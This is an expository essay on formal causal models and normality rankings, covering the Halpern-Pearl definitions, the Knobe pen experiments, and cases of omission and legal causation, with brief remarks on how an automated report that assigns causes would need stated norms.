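# Formal models of human norms for judging the behaviour of AI systems

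## Why do people who agree on the facts name different causes?

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about a particular outcome, such as the lightning strike that started one forest fire, as opposed to a general tendency, such as that of lightning to start fires. Nearly every outcome depends on a great many events, and people who ask for the cause of an accident do not expect to hear about all of them. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that people tend to single out events that broke a rule or were unusual, even when other events were just as necessary. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to capture this habit in formal models that combine a description of how events depend on one another with a description of the norms that apply. This work is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems now take part in decisions and accidents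 whose causes somebody has to name, and a program given only a record of which events depended on which has no basis for naming one over another.

### The professor and the pens

*Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) gives the standard demonstration. The receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. The assistants do take pens, and so do the faculty, despite the receptionist's repeated e-mails. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

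In *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009), each participant rated only one of two sentences, "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Participants therefore tended to deny that the assistant caused the problem, rather than just seeing the assistant as a lesser cause, even though a pen would have remained if the assistant had not taken one.

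The philosopher Julia Driver had suggested that people respond to how unusual an act is, since breaking a rule is presumably rarer than keeping one. *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) recounts that Knobe and Fraser wrote their story to test this idea. Professors in the story's department take pens all the time, so the professor's act was as ordinary as the assistant's and differed from it only in being forbidden.

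Researchers call this result a norm effect, meaning that breaking a norm changes how far people judge an agent or event to be a cause. Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 151 people, and Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, count that study as a confirmation of the effect. Schwenkler and Sievers also ran their own study, using a revised story in which the professor was either allowed or forbidden to use the pens. Agreement that he caused the problem averaged 5.32 when he was forbidden to use them and 3.70 when he was allowed to. The sample was small (126 people, 55 of whom were excluded for failing a comprehension check), but the difference was large for an experiment of this kind.

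Schwenkler and Sievers also asked participants whether the professor *took* a pen, which their version of the story left readers to infer. The rule made no real difference to the answers, which averaged 5.82 when he was forbidden to take pens and 5.97 when he was allowed to. So the rule changed people's view of what caused the problem but not their view of what the professor did. The two researchers concede that the comparison is imperfect, because the professor took a pen alone, whereas the shortage needed two people. They think the contrast suggests that "caused the problem" often serves to assign responsibility.

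### One equation and two causes

Computer scientists and philosophers represent a story like this with a causal model, a set of variables with equations saying how each one's value depends on the others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, set out the machinery in full, and the pen story needs very little of it. Let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen and 0 if he does not, let A be the same for the assistant, and let N be 1 if no pen is left when the receptionist needs one. The story then has one equation of interest:

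N = min(P, A)

The minimum of two numbers is 1 only when both are 1, so the problem arises only if both people take pens. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. Setting P and A determines N, but not the reverse. If the receptionist lost her last pens down a drain, it would not follow that anybody had taken one. The equation describes only that desk on that Monday, not pens in general.

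Whether the professor and the assistant take pens depends on background factors, such as habits, moods and who needed to write something. The modeller represents these factors as variables whose values come from outside the model. A context is a setting of these outside variables. In the story's context, both people are disposed to take a pen, so P = 1, A = 1 and N = 1. As long as no variable influences itself, directly or through other variables, a context determines every value in the model.

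An intervention sets a variable's value from outside the model, overriding its equation. To work out what would have happened if the professor had not taken a pen, we replace whatever determines P with P = 0 and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Then N = min(0, 1) = 0, so the receptionist has her pen. An intervention is only a way to work out what would follow if a variable took another value, so it need not be something a person could do.

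Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular. The model's equations describe what would happen under interventions. They do not record which event was the actual cause of another, so identifying actual causes from the equations requires a further definition.

The simplest definition, which goes back at least to David Hume, makes one event a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. It fails when there is a substitute waiting. Hitchcock and Knobe give the example of Assassin, who poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands ready to do it if Assassin does not. Victim dies, and would have died without Assassin's poison, yet Assassin plainly killed him. Writing AP for "Assassin poisons the drink", BS for "Backup stands ready", BP for "Backup poisons the drink" and D for the death, the equations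 come to this:

BP = min(BS, 1 − AP)
D = max(AP, BP)

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, devised a definition to handle such cases, and Halpern published a simpler version in 2015, usually called the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Let X stand for one variable or several taken together. That X had the value x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, when three conditions hold:

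1. X really had the value x, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is some other value for X, and some set of other variables (possibly empty), such that if one sets X to the other value and holds the variables in the set at the values they actually had, the outcome does not occur.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition largely determines which act counts as a cause. If Assassin had not poisoned the drink, Backup would have, and Victim would still have died. But Backup did not actually poison it, and if BP is held at its actual value of 0 while AP is set to 0, Victim lives. This alternative situation is called the witness, and it shows that the outcome depended on the candidate cause. Backup's standing ready has no such witness, because Victim dies from Assassin's poison whatever Backup does. The third condition prevents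 Backup from counting as part of a joint cause with Assassin. Removing both men would also save Victim, but Assassin's act meets the conditions by itself, so the pair includes more than is needed.

In the pen story, both people took pens and the problem arose, so each of them meets the first condition. Setting P to 0, with no other variable held fixed, changes N to 0, and so does setting A to 0. Each candidate cause is a single variable, so nothing can be removed from it. Both the professor and the assistant are therefore actual causes, and the definition does not rank one above the other.

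The best-known way of grading causes does not separate them either. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) describes this grade, the degree of responsibility, which Halpern and Hana Chockler introduced in 2004. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends directly on the event. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before any remaining supporter's vote decides the result, so each supporter gets 1/6. At 6 votes to 5, each gets 1. In the pen story no changes are needed, so both people get 1.

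Many philosophers would treat everything an outcome depended on as equally a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe quote John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause was the whole collection of conditions, and David Lewis, who wrote of singling out some conditions as causes that "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." Hitchcock and Knobe agree that the equations describing what depends on what should treat all factors alike, but they think judgements about actual causes should not. If everything the outcome depended on were equally a cause, they argue, the equations would already contain all the useful information and people wouldn't need the concept of an actual cause. They think the concept helps people find suitable places to intervene. For example, a student who failed a test would not have failed if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten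 the teacher, but only the first of these thoughts is useful to her. Whether this defence justifies designing an algorithm to select causes the same way is a separate dispute, since some researchers think the effect of norms on causal judgements is a bias.

### Cases with the same equations

Two different stories can also call for different judgements about causes, even when they have exactly the same pattern of dependence. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

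Suppose lightning strikes a forest (L = 1) and an arsonist drops a lit match there (M = 1). Either event would be enough to start a fire, so the forest burns according to F = max(L, M). In another story, known in the literature as "bogus prevention", an assassin plans to poison a man's coffee but changes his mind. The man's bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the coffee, and the man drinks it and survives. Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the man survives. He survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so S = max(R, B), with R = 1 and B = 1, which is the forest fire model with different letters.

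Under the modified definition, neither the lightning nor the match alone is a cause of the fire, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. The two together are a cause, and each is part of it. That seems acceptable, because most people would say that both had something to do with the fire. But then the antidote must also be part of the cause of the man's survival, and hardly anyone would credit an antidote with saving a man whose coffee had no poison in it. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the match and the antidote alike, so switching to another definition of this kind will not help.

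Adding a variable resolves this particular case. Let Z be 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison and 0 otherwise, so that Z = min(B, 1 − R) and S = max(R, Z). Z was actually 0, because there was no poison to neutralise. If we hold Z at 0 and set R to 0, the man dies, so the assassin's restraint is now a cause on its own, and the third condition rules out the antidote. The definition now gives the answer people want, but only because of how the modeller chose the variables. Halpern acknowledges that his definition yields a verdict only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can yield opposite verdicts. He counts this as a merit because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world, which he says lawyers and others already argue about.

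The same treatment does not work for the pen story. The professor and the assistant can be swapped in the equation without changing anything. Adding a variable for the department's rule would not distinguish them. The rule may affect whether the professor takes a pen, but once both people have taken one, the number left on the desk is the same whatever the rule was. The difference between the two acts is not a fact about dependence, so adding more variables of this kind will not capture it.

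Halpern and Hitchcock pair the problem of isomorphism with what they call the problem of disagreement. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them. The neighbour's failure to water them is an omission, meaning the absence of an action treated as a possible cause. The philosophers Helen Beebee and Michael Moore hold that the weather caused the death and the neighbour's negligence did not. Others disagree, and no single rule applied to the equations alone can make both camps right. Halpern and Hitchcock propose that the two camps can accept the same equations but differ over what was normal. They represent this with a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal and leaves the choice of ranking to the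 user. Someone who thinks neighbours ought to water flowers in a drought will regard the failure to water as abnormal, while someone who thinks a neighbour has no such duty will name the weather as the cause.

### What counts as a norm

The word "norm" has several meanings here. A statistical norm is what usually happens in a given kind of situation. Glasgow usually gets more rain than Milan in winter, so a winter in which it got less would depart from the norm. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen, and Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish several sources of it. Moral norms forbid what is wrong in itself, such as breaking a promise for one's own convenience. Legal norms include the duty to stop at a red light. A policy is a norm that an institution adopts for its own purposes, like the rule about the pens, and breaking it need not be wrong in itself. Norms of proper functioning apply to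 artefacts and to living things and their parts. A smoke detector should sound when there is smoke, and a heart should pump blood. This last kind matters for machines because a component can violate such a norm without anyone having to think it immoral. Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern of judgements in a story about a machine, where nobody's choices were at issue.

In this literature, normality is how far an event or situation conforms to the statistical and prescriptive norms taken to apply. Hitchcock and Knobe treat it as one overall quality. People often guess what others will do from what would be sensible, and vice versa, so a single rough sense of the normal may serve for both. This becomes awkward in the pen story, where the professor did what professors in that department usually do but violated the policy. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose (2016) compared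 three theories of actual causation with ordinary judgements about several variations on a simple scenario and found that none of the theories matched them. They proposed supplementing the causal models with norms about what people should and should not do, and setting aside what is typical.

Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that norms influence judgements about causes by affecting which alternatives people imagine. When something abnormal happens, people imagine how things would have gone if something more normal had happened instead. They seldom do the reverse. In the pen story, they imagine the professor obeying the rule, see that the problem would not have occurred, and call him the cause. The problem would also not have occurred if the assistant had left the pen she was allowed to take, but people don't tend to imagine that.

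Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's story of Mr Jones supports the part of this account that concerns frequency. Jones dies on his way home when a drugged teenager drives a truck through a red light. Some participants read that he had left work early that day and driven his regular route. Others read that he had left at his regular time and taken a scenic road. Each group also knew that he sometimes made the other departure from routine. Asked to complete his family's "if only…", people in both groups tended to undo the departure that had actually occurred. The evidence that Hitchcock and Knobe cite at this point for prescriptive norms is weaker. It comes from an unpublished study of a card game, in which people preferred to imagine a stronger losing hand rather than a weaker winning one, and a strong hand is not clearly something that ought to happen. The causal ratings are better evidence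 that rules matter, but they don't show whether imagined alternatives are the reason.

### What this means for a program that reports causes

Fearnley (2023) argues in *Norms and Causation in Artificial Morality* that machines reasoning with causal models need normative input of this kind. She focuses on artificial moral agents, which are systems built to make moral decisions. Designers have turned to causal models for these agents because decisions based on correlation have produced injustice. For example, programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend have given high risk scores to people with low incomes merely because low income correlates with reoffending.

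A causal model avoids that mistake but can count too many omissions as causes. Suppose a patient dies after nobody gives him his medicine. If the model includes the doctor's failure to give it, that failure counts as a cause of the death. If the model also includes the hospital porter's failure to give it, that counts too, since the patient would have lived if the porter had given him the medicine. Fearnley adds that, by the same reasoning, the singer Bono's failure to water her flowers would be a cause of their death. These are toy cases and she tests no working system, but the logic is hard to fault. Causal responsibility is commonly a condition of moral blame, so a program that starts from an indiscriminate list of causes will consider too many people for blame.

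She proposes letting norms decide which variables enter the model, including those for abnormal occurrences and excluding those for normal ones. Porters do not normally administer medicine and have no duty to, so the model leaves out the porter's omission. This works well for the porter and for Bono, but it is less attractive for the pens. The assistant's act was permitted and routine, so it would be left out, and the professor would remain as the only cause, much as the ratings suggest. However, the model would then no longer contain the true equation, and nobody could use it to find out that the receptionist would also have had her pen if the assistant had not taken one. An investigator needs to know such things, if only because the rule itself may be a bad one. It seems wiser to keep every relevant variable in the equations and represent the norms separately, as Halpern and Hitchcock do.

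Sytsma and colleagues describe a case similar to the pen example, in which a company mainframe crashes whenever two people are logged in at once. A temporary policy therefore allows logins only from the ground-floor terminal. Lauren logs in from that terminal. At the same moment, Jane breaks the policy by logging in from the second floor, and the system crashes. Neither knew about the other, and the system would not have crashed if only one of them had logged in. People were significantly more likely to say that Jane caused the crash than that Lauren did.

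Suppose that an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. The log shows that the agent issued the command, that an engineer had given it a password with full access, and that the backup software had skipped the previous night. The records would have survived if any one of these had been different, so the loss is the minimum of three variables, and under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition there are three causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. If company policy forbids giving agents such passwords, the pen result suggests that people will name the engineer. If policy permits the password but requires the agent to ask before deleting anything, people may name the agent, provided that they hold AI systems to rules as they do a professor. If the backup software was faulty, it violated a norm of proper functioning, which favours naming the software. The log and the equation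 are the same in all three cases. A report that names the engineer should therefore state the rule behind the choice, so that a reader who thinks the rule is mistaken, or that a different one applied, can contest the verdict without disputing the log.

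## How can a ranking of possible worlds represent what is normal?

An investigator who names the engineer as the cause of the deleted records needs a way to represent the rule behind that choice. Halpern and Hitchcock represent it with a normality ordering, which they add to the causal model and which ranks all possible worlds. A world gives a value to every variable inside the model, and these values need not satisfy the model's equations. The pen story has eight worlds, including one in which both people take a pen and the receptionist still has one left, though only an intervention could bring that about. The equations and the ordering together form an extended causal model.

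### How worlds compare

The ranking is a partial preorder, where s ⪰ t means that world s is at least as normal as world t. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ u, then s ⪰ u. World s is strictly more normal than t, written s ≻ t, if s ⪰ t but not t ⪰ s. If s ⪰ t and t ⪰ s, the two worlds are equally normal, written s ≡ t.

Because the preorder is partial, two worlds can be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. Someone who leaves two worlds incomparable declines to compare them, rather than judging them equally normal, as in a tie. Halpern and Hitchcock find this plausible when different kinds of norms are involved, or when the behaviour of different people or objects is at issue. For example, a heart that skips beats and a clerk who takes bribes both depart from a norm, but an investigator seldom has to decide which departs further.

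The ranking is based on how typical each variable's value is. If some variables have more typical values in world s than in world t, and none has a less typical value, then s is more normal than t (s ≻ t). If each world has a more typical value than the other for some variable, the two are incomparable unless there is a particular reason to rank them. When a variable depends on others, its value usually counts as typical if it obeys the variable's equation. So when somebody drops a match in dry woodland and starts a forest fire, dropping the match is abnormal, but the fire that follows is not abnormal in itself.

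### A stricter test for causes

Under the definition in the previous section, an event needs a witness to count as a cause. A witness is an alternative situation in which the outcome does not occur. In an extended model, the witness must also be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock add this condition to the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which is looser than the modified one because it sometimes lets the modeller set other variables to values they did not actually have. They say the condition can be added to any definition that uses witnesses. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed in 1986 that people tend to imagine something more normal in place of what happened, and the condition builds in this tendency.

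Suppose somebody lights a match in an ordinary room and a fire starts. The fire needs both the match (M) and oxygen (O), so F = min(M, O), the same equation as in the pen story. By the plain definition, the oxygen is as much a cause as the match. But the oxygen's witness is a world with a lit match and no oxygen. That world is much less normal than what happened, so the oxygen fails the stricter test. The match's witness is a room with air and no lit match, and the match passes. If the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ranking changes and the oxygen becomes a cause too, although the equation is the same.

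Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade the causes that pass. They grade each candidate by its most normal witness if it has several. They expect people to name the candidate with the highest grade as "the" cause, and to be reluctant to name any candidate that has a rival of equal or higher grade. The grades put causes in order but don't measure the distance between them.

### Four views about the unwatered flowers

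The homeowner's flowers, which died in hot weather after the neighbour failed to water them, show how much depends on the ranking. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if the flowers die. Then

D = H × (1 − W)

If we write each world as (H, W, D), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), where the weather is cool, nobody waters and the flowers live. The witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0), where the weather is hot, the neighbour waters and the flowers live. The heat and the omission both satisfy the plain definition, so the verdict depends on how the two witnesses rank relative to the actual world and to each other.

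Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions cause anything. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary kind of causal status, while David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count them as genuine causes. For Sarah McGrath, whether a neighbour's failure to water the flowers caused them to die depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock give a ranking of possible worlds that represents each of these positions.

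| Position on omissions | Ranking of worlds (H, W, D) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Only the heat is a cause |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Both are causes, and the heat has the higher grade |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Both are causes, with the same grade |
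| Causes if there was a duty (McGrath) | Duty: (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1). No duty: (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | The omission is a cause only if there was a duty |

Treating not acting as always more normal than acting gives Beebee and Moore's verdict. But Halpern and Hitchcock point out that it is not always clear which is which. If the hero of an action film survives poison gas by holding her breath, we could describe her as doing something or as merely not breathing. The flowers raise the same difficulty, because the weather that killed them was dry as well as hot, and dryness is an absence of rain.

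Lewis and Schaffer's ranking has a different drawback. If watering the flowers is as normal as cool weather, whoever does the watering, then every other neighbour in the street also caused the flowers to die, including those nobody had asked. Halpern and Hitchcock add that Lewis and Schaffer could instead use the ranking attributed to Dowe and Hall, but with a much smaller gap between the heat's witness and the neighbour's. Halpern and Hitchcock's formalism can represent the tie but not the size of this gap, because a partial preorder only orders worlds and doesn't measure how far apart they are.

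McGrath's position comes closest to how people talk about neighbours. A promise, a standing arrangement to water each other's plants, or the sight of wilting flowers that would take a minute to save could each make watering at least as normal as not watering. But the philosopher Jonathan Livengood put a harder case to Halpern and Hitchcock, in which the homeowner asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water the flowers. The neighbour ought to do it, but nobody expects her to. Does her unreliability make her less of a cause, and if so, can people escape moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence? Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be no less morally to blame, but that people would call her less of a cause and assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her. They leave the question to experiments and to argument about norms, which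 seems right, because the answer can't be derived from the mathematics.

It is impressive that one equation can reproduce the verdicts of all four camps, but this doesn't show that the camps disagree about what is normal. The ranking reproduces Moore's verdict, for example, but not his reason for it. He holds that causation relates events, and that an event is a change in the state of something. He could therefore agree that any decent neighbour would have watered the flowers and still deny that the neighbour's inaction caused anything.

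### The pens and the antidote again

In the pen story, the actual world, written as (P, A, N), is (1, 1, 1). The professor's witness is (0, 1, 0) and the assistant's is (1, 0, 0). Halpern and Hitchcock rank the professor's witness as more normal because nobody breaks the rule in it, so the professor is the better cause.

They don't say how normal the assistant's witness, the world in which she doesn't take a pen, is compared with the actual world, and this affects whether she counts as a cause. The assistants in the story usually take pens. If that makes taking one typical for an assistant, then the world in which she refrains is less normal than what happened, and she is not a cause at all. If taking and leaving a pen are equally normal for her, she is still a cause, but with a lower grade. The low ratings she received fit the first option. The second better fits another result, from the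 experiment by Sytsma and colleagues, in which her average rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 when the rule no longer forbade the professor to take a pen. Her act hadn't changed, so people seem to have been comparing her with him.

The antidote story shows why it helps to leave some worlds incomparable. The assassin refrained from poisoning the coffee (R = 1), the bodyguard added an antidote (B = 1) and the man survived (S = 1), with S = max(R, B). The only world that could serve as a witness for the antidote being a cause is (0, 0, 0), in which the coffee contains poison but no antidote and the man dies. People do not typically put either poison or antidote in coffee, so the witness is more typical than the actual world in lacking the antidote but less typical in containing the poison. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the witness is not at least as normal as the actual world, and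 the antidote is not a cause. The forest fire has the same equation, but the ranking gives a different result because the lightning and the match are both atypical. A forest with neither is more normal than one with both, so both still count as causes.

Like the antidote, the assassin's restraint no longer counts as a cause, because it relied on the same witness. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive, which seems reasonable, since surviving an ordinary cup of coffee hardly needs a cause. Still, they say it is arguably better to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison.

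A ranking that must compare every pair of worlds has more trouble here. In an earlier paper, *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) gave each world a whole number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. Coffee with neither poison nor antidote got 0, coffee with one of them got 1, and coffee with both got 2. They concluded that the antidote was not a cause because coffee with only poison was less normal than the actual coffee, which had only antidote. But by their own numbers both have rank 1, and their condition allows ties, so the antidote should have counted as a cause. Different numbers would repair the example, but the error shows how easily a forced comparison can produce an unintended verdict.

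### Why the ranking does not decide what would have happened

The ranking has no effect on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The receptionist would have had a pen if the assistant had left hers, however normal or abnormal that would have been. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this as a division of labour. The equations represent patterns of dependence that somebody could in principle test by intervening, and the ranking represents the norms and other contextual factors that influence judgements about causes.

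The philosopher Franz Huber has proposed a simpler approach that uses a single family of rankings for both the norms and the counterfactuals. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) reply in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* with an addition to the pen story. Let C be 1 if the head of the department forbids professors to take pens. Professor Smith wilfully ignores the policy, so if she introduces it he takes a pen anyway, and the equations have to reflect that. Yet his taking the pen is abnormal because C is 1. The model must therefore represent both that he would take the pen under the policy and that doing so would violate a norm, and one ordering cannot represent both. This objection seems decisive for the study of misconduct, where what a person would do differs from what he should do.

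Keeping the two components separate also lets Halpern and Hitchcock reply to readers who think that causation is a matter of fact and should not depend on values. They list five complaints: norms would make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context and vague. They accept all five for actual causation, which they regard as a specialised notion for assigning responsibility after the event. They deny that any apply to the equations, which are objectively right or wrong once somebody has chosen suitable variables.

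### Building the ranking from typical values

A model with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ worlds. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a doctor whose patient reports bad headaches considers stress, constricted blood vessels, aspirin and a blow to the head. With the headache, that makes five variables and 32 worlds, which can be strictly ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Fifty variables give more than a million billion worlds. Nobody could rank that many one by one, so a theory of how people judge causes should not assume that they do.

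The paper on compact representations adapts Bayesian networks, which computer scientists use to store probabilities compactly. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows lead to each variable from its parents, the few variables that directly affect it. Each variable also has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If each of fifty two-valued variables has at most three parents, the tables have at most 50 × 2³ = 400 rows. Halpern and Hitchcock keep the diagram but replace the probabilities with plausibility values. These only need to be partially ordered, so they needn't be numbers and some may be incomparable.

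For the forest fire, in which lightning (L) or a dropped match (M) is enough to burn the forest (F), the whole extended model fits on three lines:

F = max(L, M)
no lightning is more typical than lightning
no dropped match is more typical than a dropped match

Two default rules fill in the rest of the ranking. The first, which the paper calls Normal Causality, is that variables typically obey their equations, so the modeller lists only the exceptions. The second, Minimality, is that the values of different variables are incomparable unless the modeller explicitly ranks them. This gives a partial order on the eight worlds. A fire started by a match alone is more normal than a fire with both a match and lightning, and more normal than a dropped match with no fire. It is incomparable with a fire started by lightning alone, because the modeller has not ranked arson against lightning.

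The modeller can add the judgement that arson is less typical than lightning, perhaps because it is illegal, and that the absence of arson is more typical than the absence of lightning. A fire started by lightning should then be more normal than one started by an arsonist. The paper's general rule for such cases needs a small repair. It ranks one world at or below another if every plausibility value in the first is matched or exceeded by some value in the second, and a single high value in the second can match several in the first. Read literally, the rule makes a fire started by lightning exactly as normal as a forest with no lightning, no match and no fire. Pairing the values one to one removes the tie and keeps the intended ranking.

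Besides saving space, the method breaks the ranking into claims small enough to argue about. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a lawyer prosecuting an arsonist, who argues that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a lightning strike, that a statute forbade lighting fires in the forest at that time of year, and that a forest fire was the expected result of lighting one. Each claim concerns a single variable, so the defence can dispute each one separately and the jury doesn't have to compare whole worlds.

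### The modeller's freedom

By this point the modeller has chosen the variables, what is typical for each, and which comparisons to leave open. This raises the question of how much the verdict depends on these choices rather than on the world.

The choice of variables alone gives a modeller considerable freedom over what counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a serious traffic accident that an engineer blames on the design of the road, an educator on poor driving lessons, a sociologist on the pub near the highway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can support any of them. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest some limits on this choice. Separate variables should not stand for logically related events, such as Martha's saying hello and her saying hello loudly, because no intervention could bring about the loud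 greeting without the greeting. A model should also be detailed enough to distinguish rival accounts. If two people shot at a man and the question is whose bullet killed him, the model should include a variable that would differ between the two answers, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

They also suggested a test of stability. If adding more variables to a model never changes its verdict, that is a strong reason to accept the model. If the verdict kept changing, a lawyer would have good grounds to reject any particular model. In 2010 they left open whether a verdict could go on changing for ever. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) shows that it can. The proof constructs an endless sequence of models, each of which adds one variable to the last without changing the relations among the existing variables. One event is not a cause of another in the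 first model, is a cause in the second, is not in the third, and so on. The sequence is artificial, and real disputes may well settle down, but nobody can assume that adding detail will eventually settle every question about causes.

A ranking of worlds gives the modeller more freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves raise the objection that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world above every witness that would support it. A story adapted from Ned Hall shows why the ranking matters. Billy is in hospital with a mild illness. The one doctor assigned to him, out of the hospital's 100, forgets to treat him on Monday, and on Tuesday he is still ill. He would have recovered if she or any of the other 99 had treated him, which raises the question of whether all 100 doctors caused his illness to continue.

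Halpern first avoids the question by leaving the other 99 doctors out of the model, much as Fearnley leaves out the porter. The alternative is to include all the doctors and rank the worlds. In this table, a lower rank means a more normal world.

| Rank | What happens | Number of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No doctor has Billy as a patient, and none treats him | 1 |
| 1 | One doctor has him as a patient and treats him | 100 |
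| 2 | One doctor has him as a patient, and nobody treats him | 100 |
| 3 | One doctor has him as a patient, and a different one treats him | 9,900 |

The actual world has rank 2. The witness for Billy's own doctor has rank 1, so her omission is a cause. The witness for any other doctor has rank 3, so the other doctors' omissions are not causes, which is the verdict most people would want.

Suppose the hospital's lawyer builds the model. He moves the actual world to rank 0, arguing that overworked doctors forget patients all the time. No witness is then as normal as what happened, so the model counts nobody's omission as a cause. Billy's lawyer could reply by moving the worlds in rank 3 down to rank 2, since any decent doctor would help a patient whom a colleague had forgotten, and then all 100 doctors are causes. Without changing the equations, the lawyers can determine the verdict through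 the ranking, but only within the limits the equations set, because a ranking can disqualify a witness but cannot add one.

The same table creates a difficulty when Billy's doctor remembers to treat him and he recovers. This world has rank 1, and the world in which she forgets has rank 2, so the less normal world cannot serve as a witness and her treatment seems not to have caused his recovery. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this result by choosing the world of rank 0, in which she does not treat Billy and he is not her patient. The 2005 definition permits this choice, but the modified definition does not permit it for the treatment taken alone, because it holds other variables only at their actual values. An anonymous referee raised the general worry that a normal event could never count as a cause if its absence would be abnormal. Yet people do say that a doctor cured her patient by doing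 her job. An account that recognises conduct as a cause mainly when it breaks a norm is better suited to assigning blame than to giving credit.

### How far reasons can settle a ranking

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a ranking can be "defended and criticized on rational grounds", and they draw those grounds from psychology and the law. Psychological research has identified factors that affect what people find normal, including frequency, morality, institutional policy and proper functioning. In law, if a seat belt falls short of the legal standard for strength and breaks in a fatal crash, the belt can be judged a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard and broke under extreme forces, the death is blamed on the circumstances of the accident. In contract law, the terms of the contract serve as norms. In the law of civil wrongs, courts often ask what a reasonable person would have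 done. For example, if a pedestrian crossing the street legally jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander, the pedestrian is not liable, because a reasonable person would also have jumped.

The legal reply works well for seat belts because the standard existed before the crash, anyone can look it up, and a test of the belt shows whether it complied. The same approach would count against the hospital lawyer's ranking, because the hospital had assigned a doctor to Billy. But if the standard is too weak, a weak belt that meets it will be ranked as normal, and we still need a way to decide what the standard should be.

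The psychological reply lists factors that influence people's sense of the normal, but it gives no way to decide which of them should count, or which should prevail when they conflict. One of the studies that Halpern and Hitchcock cite illustrates this objection to their view. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with different moral views about abortion differed over how abnormal it was to take insufficient care of a fetus, which can lead them to name different causes of a miscarriage. Each side could defend its ranking, but with the same reasons that already divide them about abortion.

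A normality ranking based on legal norms can still disagree with legal judgments about causation. In one example, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. In law, Anne's negligence is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he acted maliciously. Halpern and Hitchcock model this with the legal scale of culpability, which runs from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intended harm, and they treat each step as less typical than the one before. Bob's malice then ranks higher as a cause than Anne's negligence, which roughly matches the law. But Anne's witness is still more normal than the actual world, so her negligence remains a lesser cause in the model, whereas in law it is not a cause at all. Halpern and Hitchcock also rank Bob's carelessness as more typical than Anne's negligence. The scale does not support this, since failing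 to notice a pool of petrol looks like negligence too.

More troublingly, a ranking can look reasonable until its consequences are worked out. Suppose two bodyguards want credit for foiling a murder. The first puts an antidote in their employer's drink. The second then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, and the man survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused his survival, since without it there would have been no poison. But if poison and antidote are each atypical, the witness (poison but no antidote) is more normal than the actual world (poison and antidote), so the antidote counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this ranking a subtle mistake. Because the poison depended on the antidote, the ranking should compare the ways in which the second bodyguard might respond to the antidote's presence or absence. It is most typical for him never to add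 poison, less typical to add it only after the antidote, and least typical to add it regardless. The witness belongs to the last of these, so it is no longer more normal than the actual world, and the antidote does not count as a cause.

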